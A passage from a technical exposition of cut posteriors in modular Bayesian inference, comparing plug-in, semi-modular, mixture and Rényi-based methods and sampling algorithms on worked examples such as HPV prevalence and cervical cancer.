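Many analysts use a cruder form of cut, called a *plug-in* analysis, in which they estimate φ from Z and then treat the estimate as exact. Here it fixes φ at 0 and gives θ a standard deviation of √(1/1,100) = 0.030, so the true offset is three standard deviations from the centre. The centre is the same as with the cut, but the plug-in leaves out the uncertainty in φ, which accounts for about 90% of the variance of θ under the cut.

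Applying the earlier remedies to the same readings shows what they do when only one module is misspecified. The power posterior raises both likelihoods to the power 0.1 and leaves the priors unchanged. The bagged posterior resamples each instrument's readings separately.

| Method | φ (truth 0) | θ (truth 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard posterior | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.48 ± 0.07 |
| Power posterior, ζ = 0.1 | 0.83 ± 0.13 | 0.08 ± 0.10 |
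| Bagged posterior, M = n | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| Plug-in | fixed at 0 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Cut posterior | 0 ± 0.10 | 0.91 ± 0.10 |
| Cut in the wrong direction | 0.91 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.10 |

Tempering makes the estimate of φ worse because it weakens the good readings by a factor of ten but leaves the bad prior on θ at full strength.

The last row protects θ instead of φ. *Enhancing Approximate Modular Bayesian Inference by Emulating the Conditional Posterior* (Hutchings, Rumsey and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where that would be sensible. A curator weighs a diamond alone a few times, then many times inside its display case, and has learned a lot about the weight of such cases by measuring similar ones. The offset here is the weight of the case, and the information about it is trusted, so the cut stops the weighings from influencing it. But a cut can make the estimate worse if it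 protects the wrong module. With the two instruments above, the belief about the offset is wrong, and the same formula puts φ at 0.91, which is further from the truth than the standard posterior.

A cut also does not repair the suspect module. If the prior on θ had a standard deviation of 0.01, the cut posterior would still put φ at 0 ± 0.10, but it would put θ at 0.09 ± 0.01, far from the true offset. Cutting is for an analyst who doubts a module but does not know how to correct it. An analyst who knew that the prior was the problem could widen it instead. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the standard posterior gives φ = 0.01 ± 0.10, almost the same as the cut posterior.

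### The closest distribution that leaves φ alone

Why keep the ordinary rule for θ given φ, rather than some other way of combining the modules? One answer uses relative entropy. Let q(θ, φ) be any candidate for the joint distribution. Its relative entropy from the standard posterior splits into two parts:

$$D\big(q(\theta,\phi)\,\|\,p(\theta,\phi\mid Y,Z)\big) = D\big(q(\phi)\,\|\,p(\phi\mid Y,Z)\big) + E_{q(\phi)}\Big[D\big(q(\theta\mid\phi)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid Y,\phi)\big)\Big]$$

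If we require q(φ) = p(φ|Z), so that Y has no influence on φ, the first part is fixed. The second can't be negative and is zero only if q(θ|φ) equals p(θ|Y,φ), so the minimum is at the cut posterior. Lipman and Rodriguez (2024), in *On Data Analysis Pipelines and Modular Bayesian Modeling*, adapt this result from Yu, Nott and Smith (2023). They add that the remaining gap equals the relative entropy between the cut and full posteriors for φ, so it measures how strongly the suspect data would have moved φ.

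In the two-instrument example, the gap is 21.8. Lipman and Rodriguez treat the plug-in as another distribution with the same p(φ|Z), but with θ drawn as if φ always equaled its estimate. That adds 4.5 to the gap. They are interested in multi-step analyses such as those in political science, where researchers estimate legislators' preferences from votes and then use the estimates in a regression as if they were known values.

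This optimality is limited because it is defined by closeness to a posterior that the analyst has already declined to trust, and it doesn't show that φ should depend on Z alone. The justification for that must come from the trusted module. Nott and colleagues argue that a modular analysis of a misspecified model can remain meaningful when some of its submodels are correctly specified. In a cut model with a sound first module, p(φ|Z) is an ordinary posterior from a model that the analyst is willing to act on, but the distribution of θ is not.

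Plummer (2014), in *Cuts in Bayesian graphical models*, raises the more basic objection that a cut posterior can't be the coherent belief of any one person, because someone who had seen both datasets and accepted the joint model would have to let Y revise φ. He suggests that the cut posterior may instead represent a consensus of two people who see different datasets and exchange only summaries, as scientists often do.

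### Papillomavirus and cervical cancer

In his main example, Plummer asks how cervical cancer rates depend on infection with human papillomavirus (HPV). About 20 types of HPV cause the disease. The data come from 13 countries, and he uses the oldest age group in the surveys, women aged 55 to 64.

In country i, a survey tested N_i women and found Z_i infected with a high-risk type. Cancer registries recorded Y_i cases over T_i woman-years. The model is

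$$Z_i \sim \text{Binomial}(N_i,\phi_i), \qquad Y_i \sim \text{Poisson}\big(T_i\, e^{\theta_1+\theta_2\phi_i}\big)$$

where φ_i is the true share of women infected. The survey module assumes little beyond fair sampling. The cancer module assumes that the logarithm of the cancer rate rises in a straight line with prevalence, and that all 13 countries lie exactly on that line. Plummer calls this dose-response relationship speculative, which is his reason for cutting it off from the estimates of prevalence.

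The standard and cut posteriors for the slope θ₂ overlapped little. A rough calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows why the feedback is so strong. If a survey finds 10 infections among 150 women, the estimated prevalence is 6.7%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If a registry records 200 cancer cases, the log of the cancer rate has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the line relating the log rate to prevalence has known coefficients and a slope of 15, that 0.07 becomes a prevalence error of 0.07/15, or about half a percentage point. The registry would then appear to measure HPV prevalence four times as precisely as the survey that tested for the virus.

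The study shows that the choice of whether to cut matters more than the usual credible intervals would reveal, but it can't show that the cut estimate is better, because nobody knows the true slope.

The slope varies far more between plausible sets of prevalences than it does for any single set, so the "rate of missing information" Plummer reports is high, at 0.98. A plug-in analysis, which treats the prevalences as known, would keep only about 2% of the variance and make the interval for the slope roughly seven times too narrow.

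Contamination can also be mild. In *Stochastic approximation cut algorithm for inference in modularized Bayesian models*, Liu and Goudie (2021) simulated 100 groups of 20 observations, with a model that assumed normally distributed group means, then moved the first group's mean to 10, about seven standard deviations out. A large variance within that group makes its outlying mean slightly less improbable under the model, so feedback pushes the estimate of that variance up. The true variance was 1.60. The standard posterior gave 1.69 (95% interval 0.91 to 3.76), and the cut posterior gave 1.58 (0.88 to 3.18). The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in estimating a variance from 20 observations.

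Drug researchers also use cuts so that data on a drug's effects don't revise their estimate of how its concentration changes in the body. Studies of air pollution and health use them too.

### Why the obvious sampler goes wrong

The standard posterior is easy to sample even though it contains p(Y|φ). MCMC works with the joint density of θ and φ, which is a product of known factors, so the program never has to calculate the integral. The cut posterior divides that product by p(Y|φ):

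$$p_{\text{cut}}(\theta,\phi) \;\propto\; \frac{p(Z\mid\phi)\,p(Y\mid\theta,\phi)\,p(\phi)\,p(\theta)}{p(Y\mid\phi)}$$

Because the integral no longer cancels, an exact sampler would have to compute it, over all the parameters in θ, at every φ it visits. Removing the feedback therefore takes much more computation than including it.

WinBUGS and OpenBUGS avoid the integral by alternating between updating φ using only Z and updating θ using Y and the new φ. This works if the second update draws θ afresh from p(θ|Y,φ), but usually no such draw is available, and the program takes one MCMC step instead. That step starts from a θ suited to the previous φ and moves only part of the way towards values suited to the new one. In ordinary MCMC, the update of φ depends on the current θ, which cancels the resulting discrepancies. The cut removes the terms that do this, so the discrepancies remain.

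The two instruments make the error visible. Suppose each step draws a new φ from p(φ|Z), and the update of θ keeps a fraction ρ of θ's distance from the centre of p(θ|Y,φ), adding just enough noise to maintain the right spread. If φ were held fixed, any ρ below 1 would lead to the correct distribution in the end. With φ changing at every step, the long-run variance of θ is

$$\text{Var}(\theta) = s^2 + \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}\,v$$

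Here s² = 0.0009 is the variance of θ at a fixed φ, and v = 0.0083 is the variance that uncertainty in φ should add. With ρ = 0 the standard deviation is the correct 0.096. It falls to 0.061 with ρ = 0.5 and to 0.037 with ρ = 0.9, not far above the plug-in's 0.030, because a slow sampler responds to the average φ instead of the current one. Running the sampler for longer doesn't help, because it has already converged to the wrong distribution.

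Plummer saw this on the HPV data. He ran three of OpenBUGS's update methods, each with two chains from different starting points. For each method the two chains agreed, which is the usual sign of success, but the three methods gave different distributions for the slope. The program's default method did not give the distribution closest to the right answer, and identifying the closest one required a separate calculation.

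He proved that the limiting distribution depends on the update method and so isn't well defined. Published analyses that used the cut function may therefore depend on a software setting as well as the data and the model. He recommends at least checking whether the answer changes with the sampling method.

### Sampling from the cut posterior

The safest remedy is *multiple imputation*, also known as nested MCMC. The analyst draws many values of φ from p(φ|Z), runs a complete MCMC for θ at each one, and pools the results. For the HPV slope, Plummer used 1,000 values. With only 20 values and a normal approximation, he still captured the centre and width of the distribution, but the tails were less accurate. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel, but each must continue long enough that its starting point no longer affects the draws.

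He also proposes *tempered* steps, which move from the old φ to the new one gradually along the line between them instead of in a single jump. The sampler updates θ at each of m points along the line and keeps only the last value. When the steps are small, θ can adjust to each change in φ. On the HPV data, the results stabilized between m = 64 and m = 128. He describes the justification as heuristic, and the user has to find a sufficient m by trial and error.

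Hutchings and colleagues reduce the number of runs by fitting a simple distribution to θ at a few values of φ, then using a statistical model to predict its parameters at other values. For the two instruments, θ given φ is normal with a constant variance and a mean that is linear in φ, so two runs would be enough to learn the whole relationship. More complicated relationships need more runs, and the method's accuracy depends on choosing a suitable family of distributions.

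Liu and Goudie's *stochastic approximation cut algorithm* (SACut) estimates the missing integral by running two chains side by side. An auxiliary chain moves among a fixed set of φ values (70 in the grouped example) and adjusts a weight for each until it visits them all equally often. The weights are then proportional to p(Y|φ). Reweighting the θ values this chain has collected gives an approximate p(θ|Y,φ) for any φ, and the main chain draws θ from that approximation. To prove convergence, Liu and Goudie round θ to a chosen number of decimal places. The rounding introduces a bias, but the bound on it falls tenfold with each extra decimal place.

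They compared methods on a regression designed to be hard for nested MCMC, in which θ depended strongly on φ and the inner sampler took tiny steps. The table gives the mean squared error in θ, multiplied by 1,000, and the running time in minutes.

| Method | Error, 1 coefficient | Time | Error, 20 coefficients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinBUGS-style sampler | 355 | 1 | 16,388 | 2 |
| Nested MCMC, 200 inner steps | 0.158 | 182 | 249 | 259 |
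| Nested MCMC, 1,000 inner steps | 0.109 | 910 | 1.86 | 1,010 |
| Coupled chains | 0.114 | 22 | 1.36 | 2,030 |
| SACut | 0.112 | 311 | 1.42 | 1,239 |

The coupled-chains method, from Jacob, O'Leary and Atchadé (2020), runs pairs of chains until they meet, which lets it remove the bias of a finite run. With one coefficient, 95% of pairs met within 44 steps, and the method was by far the fastest of the accurate ones. With 20 coefficients, 95% of pairs met within 3,525 steps, and the method lost its speed advantage.

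The time comparison somewhat favors SACut, because SACut and the coupled chains ran on ten processor cores while nested MCMC ran on one, even though its separate runs for each φ value could also run in parallel. The errors are more informative than the times. The WinBUGS-style sampler was wrong by a factor of thousands, and a standard convergence check would have detected the problem here, unlike on the HPV data.

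### Cutting without the upstream data

Research groups often publish draws from p(φ|Z) without releasing Z. The data may be private medical records, or the model may be too large for anyone else to run. Multiple imputation can use these draws directly, but it is slow. Faster methods based on variational Bayes usually need the first module's data and model.

Song, Pramanik and Datta (2025), in *Neural Variational Cut Posteriors without Upstream Data*, remove that requirement with a method called NeVI-Cut. It follows from the earlier split of relative entropy. Once p(φ|Z) is fixed, only the average over φ of the second part is left to minimise, and N published draws φ₁, …, φ_N can stand in for that average:

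$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(q(\theta\mid\phi_i)\,\|\,p(\theta\mid Y,\phi_i)\big)$$

Here q is a *normalizing flow*, an invertible function that uses a neural network to turn simple random numbers into draws from a complicated distribution. The network takes φ as an input, so a single training run covers every φ. The training objective uses only the second module's likelihood and prior.

One application of NeVI-Cut estimates the causes of child deaths in Mozambique. Interviewers ask relatives about a death, and an algorithm assigns a cause, often wrongly. Researchers estimated how often the algorithm confuses one cause with another by using deaths from a separate project, where the causes are better established. The data on those deaths are not public, but draws of the error rates are available. In this model, φ is the table of error rates, Y is the algorithm's counts for Mozambique,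 and θ is the true share of deaths from each cause. The cut stops Y from revising φ, which was estimated from the deaths with better-established causes. Some of the resulting distributions were skewed or had several peaks. NeVI-Cut reproduced these shapes closely, while versions with a standard parametric family smoothed them into single peaks. Each analysis of newborn deaths took about 4 minutes with NeVI-Cut, compared with 5 to 6 minutes with nested MCMC.

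NeVI-Cut saved more time in a study of air pollution and heart disease deaths in California, whose second module has 2,737 parameters. It took 35 hours, while nested MCMC took 330, and the results were nearly identical. A version using normal distributions took less than two hours but understated the uncertainty.

Song and colleagues also prove that a large enough network and enough draws can make the error as small as desired. Their bound on the network's size grows exponentially with the number of parameters in φ, so it is of little use when φ has dozens of them. The agreement with nested MCMC is better evidence, but nested MCMC was too slow to run for a study of where medieval documents were written, which had 9,503 parameters in the first module. Song and colleagues instead checked predictions for 40 documents whose origins were known, and NeVI-Cut did about as well as an earlier neural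 method. These predictions don't establish that either method found the true cut posterior.

### More than two modules

Real models rarely divide neatly into two modules. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (Liu and Goudie, 2024) gives rules for cutting feedback in any model that can be drawn as a *directed acyclic graph*, a loop-free diagram whose arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it.

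To build a module, the analyst starts from a group of observations and follows the arrows backwards, collecting every parameter on the way and stopping each path at the first observation outside the group. The resulting module is self-contained, meaning that it has its own posterior. Modules can overlap; for example, the pollution and health modules both contain φ.

The analyst then orders the modules. If an arrow leads from a shared quantity to something that only module B contains, module A can be the parent and B the child. When the arrows allow either order, the analyst should normally make the suspect module the child. The parent's parameters then depend only on the parent's data. For each draw of the shared parameters, the analyst holds them fixed and updates the child's remaining parameters in the usual way.

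Liu and Goudie illustrate this with a health study that records only a rough substitute for each person's exposure, such as a questionnaire. A small validation study records both the questionnaire and the true exposure, but no health outcomes. Either study can be the parent. If the validation study is the parent, it alone determines how the questionnaire relates to exposure, and the main study uses that relationship to estimate the effect on health. The rules also allow the opposite order, but then the cut posterior ignores the validation data completely, because the main study's module contains every parameter in the model and leaves nothing for the validation study to estimate.

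To get a third module, the analyst splits one of the first two and orders the pieces by the same reasoning. In the health study, one piece of the validation data can determine how exposure varies with people's other characteristics, the next how the questionnaire relates to exposure, and the main study comes last. Splitting a module leaves the distributions for the others unchanged, so the analyst can keep splitting without starting again. For any number of modules the cut posterior is

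$$p_{\text{cut}}(\Theta\mid X) = \prod_{M} p\big(\Theta_{\text{new in } M}\;\big|\;X_M,\;\Theta_{\text{shared with ancestors of } M}\big)$$

where Θ stands for all the parameters, X for all the data and X_M for the data in module M. Each module settles the parameters that no earlier module has settled, using its own data and whatever it inherits. With two modules this reduces to p(φ|Z) p(θ|Y,φ). Liu and Goudie also extend the relative entropy argument to their general two-module form.

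The framework also allows a cut within a single module, for a parameter whose prior the analyst trusts more than the data. The parameter keeps its prior, and the data update only the other parameters, conditional on it. The curator's cut for the diamond has this form if the knowledge about display cases is a prior rather than a dataset.

These rules determine which cuts a graph permits, but the analyst has to rank the modules by reliability. The rules also treat each cut as complete. A suspect module may hold some information about φ worth keeping, which is the reason for partial cuts and for tests of whether to cut at all.

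## When a cut helps, when it costs, and partial cuts

The cut posterior did well in the two-instrument example because the second instrument was off by 1, ten times the standard deviation that the analyst's prior gave the offset. If the second instrument were accurate and both sets of readings averaged 0, both posteriors for φ would centre on the true value, but the standard deviation would be 0.07 for the standard posterior and 0.10 for the cut posterior. The analyst would need another 91 readings from the first instrument for the cut posterior to match the standard posterior's precision, so in this case the cut discards a lot of good information.

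### Bias against variance

Imagine that the analyst repeats the whole experiment many times. The cut estimate of φ has a typical (root mean square) error of 0.10, whatever the offset. The standard estimate has a smaller random error, 0.055, but it absorbs nearly half of the offset b as bias:

$$\text{mean squared error} = 0.055^2 + (0.476\,b)^2$$

The standard and cut estimates are equally accurate at an offset of about 0.18, so the prior can be wrong by nearly two of its own standard deviations before cutting improves the estimate. At larger offsets, the cut estimate is much more accurate. At an offset of 1, the standard estimate has a typical error of 0.48.

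Since the analyst doesn't know the offset, a choice between all of the feedback and none of it is uncomfortable.

### Tempering only the suspect module

Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, proposed a family of posteriors between the two extremes. The analyst picks an influence parameter γ between 0 and 1 and proceeds in four steps.

1. Make a copy of θ, called θ̃, with the same prior.
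2. Fit φ and θ̃ to both datasets, raising only the suspect likelihood to the power γ:

$$p_\gamma(\varphi,\tilde\theta \mid Y,Z) \;\propto\; p(Z\mid\varphi)\,p(Y\mid\varphi,\tilde\theta)^{\gamma}\,p(\varphi)\,p(\tilde\theta)$$

3. Keep the draws of φ and discard those of θ̃.
4. For each φ, draw θ from the ordinary p(θ|Y,φ), with the suspect data back at full strength.

The result is the *semi-modular posterior*, which equals the cut posterior at γ = 0 and the standard posterior at γ = 1. It always gives the trusted data Z full weight, whereas an ordinary power posterior would downweight Z too.

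The copy is necessary because discounted data are a poor basis for estimating θ. For the two instruments, with the true values φ = 0 and θ = 1, the posteriors are:

| Influence γ | φ | Discarded copy θ̃ (mean) | θ after the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 0.48 ± 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.48 ± 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.61 ± 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.83 ± 0.09 |
| 0 (cut) | 0 ± 0.10 | 0 | 0.91 ± 0.10 |

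(The copy has the same mean as φ only because the prior on the offset happens to carry the same weight as the trusted readings.)

Lowering γ has a very uneven effect on φ. Discounting the suspect readings tenfold (γ = 0.1) still leaves φ at 0.33, because the main problem is the wrong prior on the offset θ, which tempering does not loosen. γ affects only the noise in the readings, so Y has a weight of 1/(0.001/γ + 0.01) as evidence about φ. Setting γ = 0.1 therefore lowers the weight only from 91 to 50. γ has to be far below 0.1 before the noise term dominates.

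An alternative is to temper the whole feedback term, using p(φ|Z) p(Y|φ)^γ as the distribution for φ. The weight of Y then falls in proportion to γ, and γ = 0.1 gives φ = 0.08. Nicholls, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe this version in *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference*, but say they do not know how to implement it, because p(Y|φ) is the integral that makes cut posteriors hard to sample. They also show that in normal models like this one, both schemes produce the same posteriors at different settings, so a value of γ can only be interpreted for a given scheme and model.

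### Choosing the influence by prediction

Carmona and Nicholls choose γ by predictive accuracy. For each value on a grid, they estimate the average log-probability that the semi-modular posterior would give to new data, then take the value with the highest estimate. They put the total computing time at about ten times that of a standard analysis if they run the values of γ in parallel.

Their simulated test used a milder version of the two-instrument problem, with 25 trusted readings of standard deviation 2 and 50 suspect readings of standard deviation 1. The true offset was 1, and its prior had standard deviation 0.5. By direct calculation, the typical error in the estimate of φ is 0.40 with the cut, 0.45 with the standard posterior and 0.37 at the best influence, about 0.03.

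Carmona and Nicholls used the score to choose a value for each of 1,000 simulated datasets, and the value was strictly between 0 and 1 in 36% of them. The chosen posterior had a smaller error in φ than the cut posterior in 46% of datasets and a larger one in 0.2%. In the remaining 53.8% the errors were equal because the chosen posterior was the cut posterior. These figures overstate how well the score would work in practice, because it was computed from the true distribution of the data, which an analyst would have to estimate.

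They also reanalysed archaeological data on farming around early Mesopotamian cities. The hypothesis was that as cities grew, farmers spread over more land and manured each field less. Nitrogen levels in ancient grain carry information about manuring, but the manure level is missing for about half of the samples. The suspect module relates manure level to the size of the site, and a negative coefficient on size supports the hypothesis.

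The predictive score was best at γ = 0.82, where the odds that the coefficient is negative were 117 to 1, compared with 5.5 to 1 under a full cut. Carmona and Nicholls attribute the weaker result to *dilution*, in which filling in the missing manure levels without using site size adds noise and pulls the estimated effect towards zero. The opposite worry is that, with feedback, a module that assumes a relation between site size and manuring helps to fill in the manure levels that then serve as evidence for that relation. How much this matters depends on how wrong the module is, which a predictive score doesn't measure directly.

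On the data about papillomavirus and cervical cancer, the cut posterior scored best for predicting the infection surveys, and the standard posterior scored best for predicting the cancer counts. Unlike the cut posterior, the standard posterior can move the infection rates towards values that fit the cancer counts, which naturally helps it predict those counts. Carmona and Nicholls instead attribute its better predictions to the reliable survey data, which they say help to correct the cancer module, but the cut posterior uses those data too.

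So the analyst still has to decide which predictions matter. Nicholls and colleagues acknowledge that people often care more about the parameters than about prediction, and see no general answer to this problem. They do note that if θ consists of many similar unknowns and the true values of a few are available, the analyst can hold those values out and choose the influence that recovers them best.

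### When only the cut posterior finds the truth

Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, give conditions under which cutting is clearly right. They assume that some value φ₀ gives the true distribution for the trusted module's part of the data, and that no value of θ makes the suspect module correct. If the observations are independent and some smoothness conditions hold, the cut posterior for φ concentrates on φ₀. The standard posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value, and if that differs from φ₀, the standard posterior probability of a small neighbourhood of φ₀ goes to zero.

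The two-instrument model is not misspecified in this sense. Its prior makes an offset of 1 very improbable but not impossible, so enough data can overcome the prior. With 100 times as many readings from each instrument, the standard posterior for φ would be centred at 0.01.

A regression from Pompe, Kasprzak and Jacob (2021), in *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap*, does fit the assumptions. The trusted module has observations with mean φ, and the true φ is 0. The suspect module has outcomes with mean φ + θx, but the actual mean is 1 + x. The model thus forces the line's intercept to equal φ, although the real intercept is 1. With x distributed around 1 with variance 1, their formulas give these limits for unlimited data:

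| | φ | Slope θ |
|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 0 | 1 |
| Standard posterior | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Cut posterior | 0 | 1.50 |

The cut gets φ exactly right but makes the slope estimate worse. When φ was free to vary, the standard posterior could raise the intercept part of the way towards 1. The cut prevents that adjustment, so the whole error goes into the slope. An analyst who cares mainly about the slope would have done better without the cut.

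Most decisions are less clear than this, because nobody can tell whether the suspect module is wrong enough to matter. To study these cases, Frazier and Nott assume that the suspect module's error shrinks like 1/√n as the sample size n grows. This assumption keeps bias and sampling error at a similar size, so that neither dominates the analysis, but real errors aren't expected to behave this way.

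Under this assumption, the cut estimate of φ is unbiased in large samples but usually has a larger variance than the standard estimate. The standard estimate has the smallest variance available and a bias of unknown size. Both estimates of θ can be biased.

### Mixing the two posteriors

Frazier and Nott use this trade-off to choose a compromise. For φ, they take a weighted mixture of the cut and standard posteriors:

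$$p_\omega(\varphi) = (1-\omega)\,p(\varphi\mid Z) + \omega\,p(\varphi\mid Y,Z)$$

As in the other schemes, θ then follows its usual distribution given φ. For a single parameter the weight is

$$\omega = \min\left\{1,\;\frac{v_{\text{cut}} - v_{\text{full}}}{(m_{\text{cut}} - m_{\text{full}})^2}\right\}$$

where m and v are the means and variances of the two posteriors for φ. (If the cut variance is the smaller one, ω is 0.) The numerator is the precision that feedback would buy, and the denominator is the squared distance by which feedback moves the estimate. A large move suggests bias, so the weight on the standard posterior falls.

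For the two instruments, ω is 0.021/d², capped at 1, where d is the difference between the instruments' averages and 0.021 is the variance the joint model predicts for that difference. The mixture therefore uses the full feedback if the averages differ by no more than one predicted standard deviation, 0.145, and reduces it quickly beyond that. When d is 1, ω is 0.02 and φ has a mean of 0.01.

The typical errors in the estimate of φ over repeated experiments are:

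| True offset | Cut | Standard | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.109 |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.153 | 0.115 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.479 | 0.102 |

The mixture gets most of the benefit of feedback when the second instrument is accurate and does little harm when it is very inaccurate. It does worse than the cut between these extremes, where the disagreement is large enough to do harm but too small to distinguish from noise.

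Frazier and Nott prove a stronger result for larger problems. They measure *posterior risk*, the expected loss (squared error, for instance) of a draw from the posterior, which increases with unnecessary width as well as with bias. When misspecification shrinks like 1/√n, the mixture's risk in large samples is no higher than the cut posterior's, whatever the size of the bias. It is also no higher than the standard posterior's if the squared bias that cutting removes is at least as large as the variance it adds. If the suspect module is grossly wrong, the mixture converges to the cut posterior.

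The guarantee holds only if the cut loses comparable amounts of information about several quantities, which requires at least three shared parameters. Similarly, Charles Stein showed that pulling estimated means towards a common point beats leaving them alone only if there are three or more means. The two instruments share only one quantity, so the theorem doesn't cover them, which is why the mixture can lose in the table above.

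The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Frazier and Nott simulated 100 groups of J observations in which the first group had an outlying mean of 50/J, and they measured the risk for that group's standard deviation alone. These are the risks, multiplied by 100:

| Observations per group | Outlying mean | Cut | Standard | Mixture | Average ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10.54 | 8,679 | 10.54 | 0.00 |
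| 10 | 5 | 3.58 | 4.69 | 2.97 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.47 | 1.31 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The mixture matched or beat both alternatives throughout. The top row shows that wrongly keeping feedback can increase risk much more than wrongly cutting it.

Frazier and Nott also returned to the Mesopotamian data. When they chose the weight to suit the site-size coefficient, their formula gave a full cut, whereas predictive accuracy had given 0.82. When they chose it to suit each of five site effects in the same module, the weights ranged from 0.2 to 1. Weights on the two scales aren't directly comparable, but a full cut means the same thing on both. The evidence for the archaeological hypothesis therefore depends a good deal on the goal the analyst uses to choose the weight.

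### Which module is at fault

A large gap between the cut and standard posteriors is a sign that the modules conflict, but it does not identify the faulty module. In the two-instrument example, the averages differ by about seven times the standard deviation that the joint model predicts. Suppose instead that the first instrument is the biased one, so that Z averages 1 and Y averages 0, while the true φ is 0. The averages differ by just as much as before, but the cut posterior puts φ at 1.00, the standard posterior at 0.52, and the mixture, which gives most of its weight to the cut posterior, at 0.99.

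All of the favourable theory assumes that the trusted module is right. The analyst has to justify this assumption from knowledge of how the data were collected.

The analyst can also try to improve the suspect module. In *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, Frazier and Nott (2022) replace the module's likelihood with a loss function based only on the features of the data that matter. Each module then gets its own learning rate, which sets the weight of its loss relative to the prior. If the cut and standard posteriors agree after the replacement, the analyst has probably found what was wrong.

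For the cancer data, the obvious assumption to doubt was the Poisson distribution, under which the variance of a count equals its mean. Frazier and Nott used a *quasi-likelihood*, which lets the variance be a chosen multiple of the mean. Even with a multiple of 150, which makes the standard deviation about 12 times the Poisson value, the standard posterior stayed in a region where the cut posterior puts little probability. Extra scatter in the counts is therefore not a convincing explanation for the disagreement, and the assumed straight-line relation between infection and the log cancer rate may still be the cause.

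The same paper also makes it practical to temper the whole feedback term. Frazier and Nott prove that, in large samples, θ given φ is approximately normal, with a centre and spread that depend on φ. This gives a quick approximation to the integral p(Y|φ). On the cancer data, tempering with this approximation gave similar results to Carmona and Nicholls's scheme.

### A bad prior inside the trusted module

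The trusted module includes the prior on φ, so cutting does not protect against a poor choice of that prior. Tan, Nott and Frazier (2025), in *Optimization-centric Cutting Feedback for Semiparametric Models*, simulated 20 readings from a trusted instrument and 1,000 from a suspect one. The true φ was 5, but its prior was centred at 10 with standard deviation 1. The true offset was also 5, but its prior was centred at 0 with the same standard deviation.

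They propose changing the way the prior enters. An ordinary posterior is the distribution that minimises a sum of two terms, the expected misfit to the data and the relative entropy from the prior. Tan and colleagues replace relative entropy with *Rényi divergence*:

$$D_\alpha(q\,\|\,p) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\int q(\varphi)^{\alpha}\,p(\varphi)^{1-\alpha}\,d\varphi$$

This approaches relative entropy as α approaches 1. In their simulations, smaller values of α weakened the pull of a conflicting prior. They make the replacement in both modules and still keep Y from influencing φ. Over 1,000 datasets, the results for φ were:

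| Method | Bias | Typical error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard posterior | 0.45 | 0.50 | 43% |
| Ordinary cut | 0.24 | 0.32 | 81% |
| Rényi cut, α = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 99.5% |
| Rényi cut, α = 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 100% |

A nominal 95% interval that always contains the true value is wider than it needs to be, so the protection reduces precision. With a vague prior on φ, the ordinary cut's interval already contained the true value 94% of the time.

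The main use is in *semiparametric* models, where one of the unknowns is a curve or distribution. The prior on a curve can remain influential even in a large dataset and distort estimates of the other parameters. Tan and colleagues prove that their cut posteriors still concentrate in such models, under conditions on the priors and the losses. They apply the method to hidden confounding in causal studies and to *copulas*, which describe how variables depend on one another separately from how each is distributed.

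### Is a cut posterior a legitimate belief?

Plummer objected that a cut posterior can't be any one person's coherent belief. Nicholls and colleagues reply that Bayes' rule is not the only consistent way to update. They build on Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, who update a prior using a loss function that measures how badly each parameter value fits the data. The resulting Gibbs posterior is proportional to the prior times e to the minus the loss. It is the ordinary Bayesian posterior when the loss is the negative log-likelihood.

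One of the central requirements is *order coherence*. Someone who receives the data in two batches, and uses the posterior from one as the prior for the other, must end up with the same beliefs as someone who receives everything at once. For the cut posterior the loss is

$$-\log p(Z\mid\varphi) \;-\; \log p(Y\mid\theta,\varphi) \;+\; \log p(Y\mid\varphi)$$

The last term removes the feedback, but it also violates the original theory's assumption that the losses from separate batches add up. Because both batches depend on the same unknown θ, p(Y₁,Y₂|φ) is not p(Y₁|φ) times p(Y₂|φ).

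Nicholls and colleagues solve this by letting the loss depend on current beliefs. After the first batch, the agent has learned something about θ, so the appropriate term for the second batch is log p(Y₂|Y₁,φ). The terms then add up correctly:

$$\log p(Y_1\mid\varphi) + \log p(Y_2\mid Y_1,\varphi) = \log p(Y_1,Y_2\mid\varphi)$$

They call this property *prequential additivity* and prove that it is enough for order coherence. The proof covers the cut posterior and several semi-modular schemes. Cutting behaves better than coarsening in this respect, because the effect of coarsening almost disappears if the analyst coarsens each observation separately.

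The reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but not the whole objection. Nicholls and colleagues start from the cut posterior and derive the loss that produces it, and they admit that the discussion feels circular because this loss depends on the prior. Their theorem shows that a person with this loss should update in this way, but it gives no reason to adopt the loss. To justify that choice, the analyst still needs grounds for distrusting one module. The proof also assumes that γ is fixed, but in practice analysts choose it after looking at the data.

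### Coverage and the posterior bootstrap

Even when there is good reason to cut, the cut posterior may have the wrong width. Pompe and colleagues prove that in large samples it is approximately normal around a two-step estimate, which takes the best-fitting φ for the trusted module and then the best-fitting θ given that φ. Its credible sets for φ have the right coverage if the trusted module is correct. Its credible sets for θ may not, because the suspect module's noise model can be wrong and because the cut posterior ignores correlation between the two datasets.

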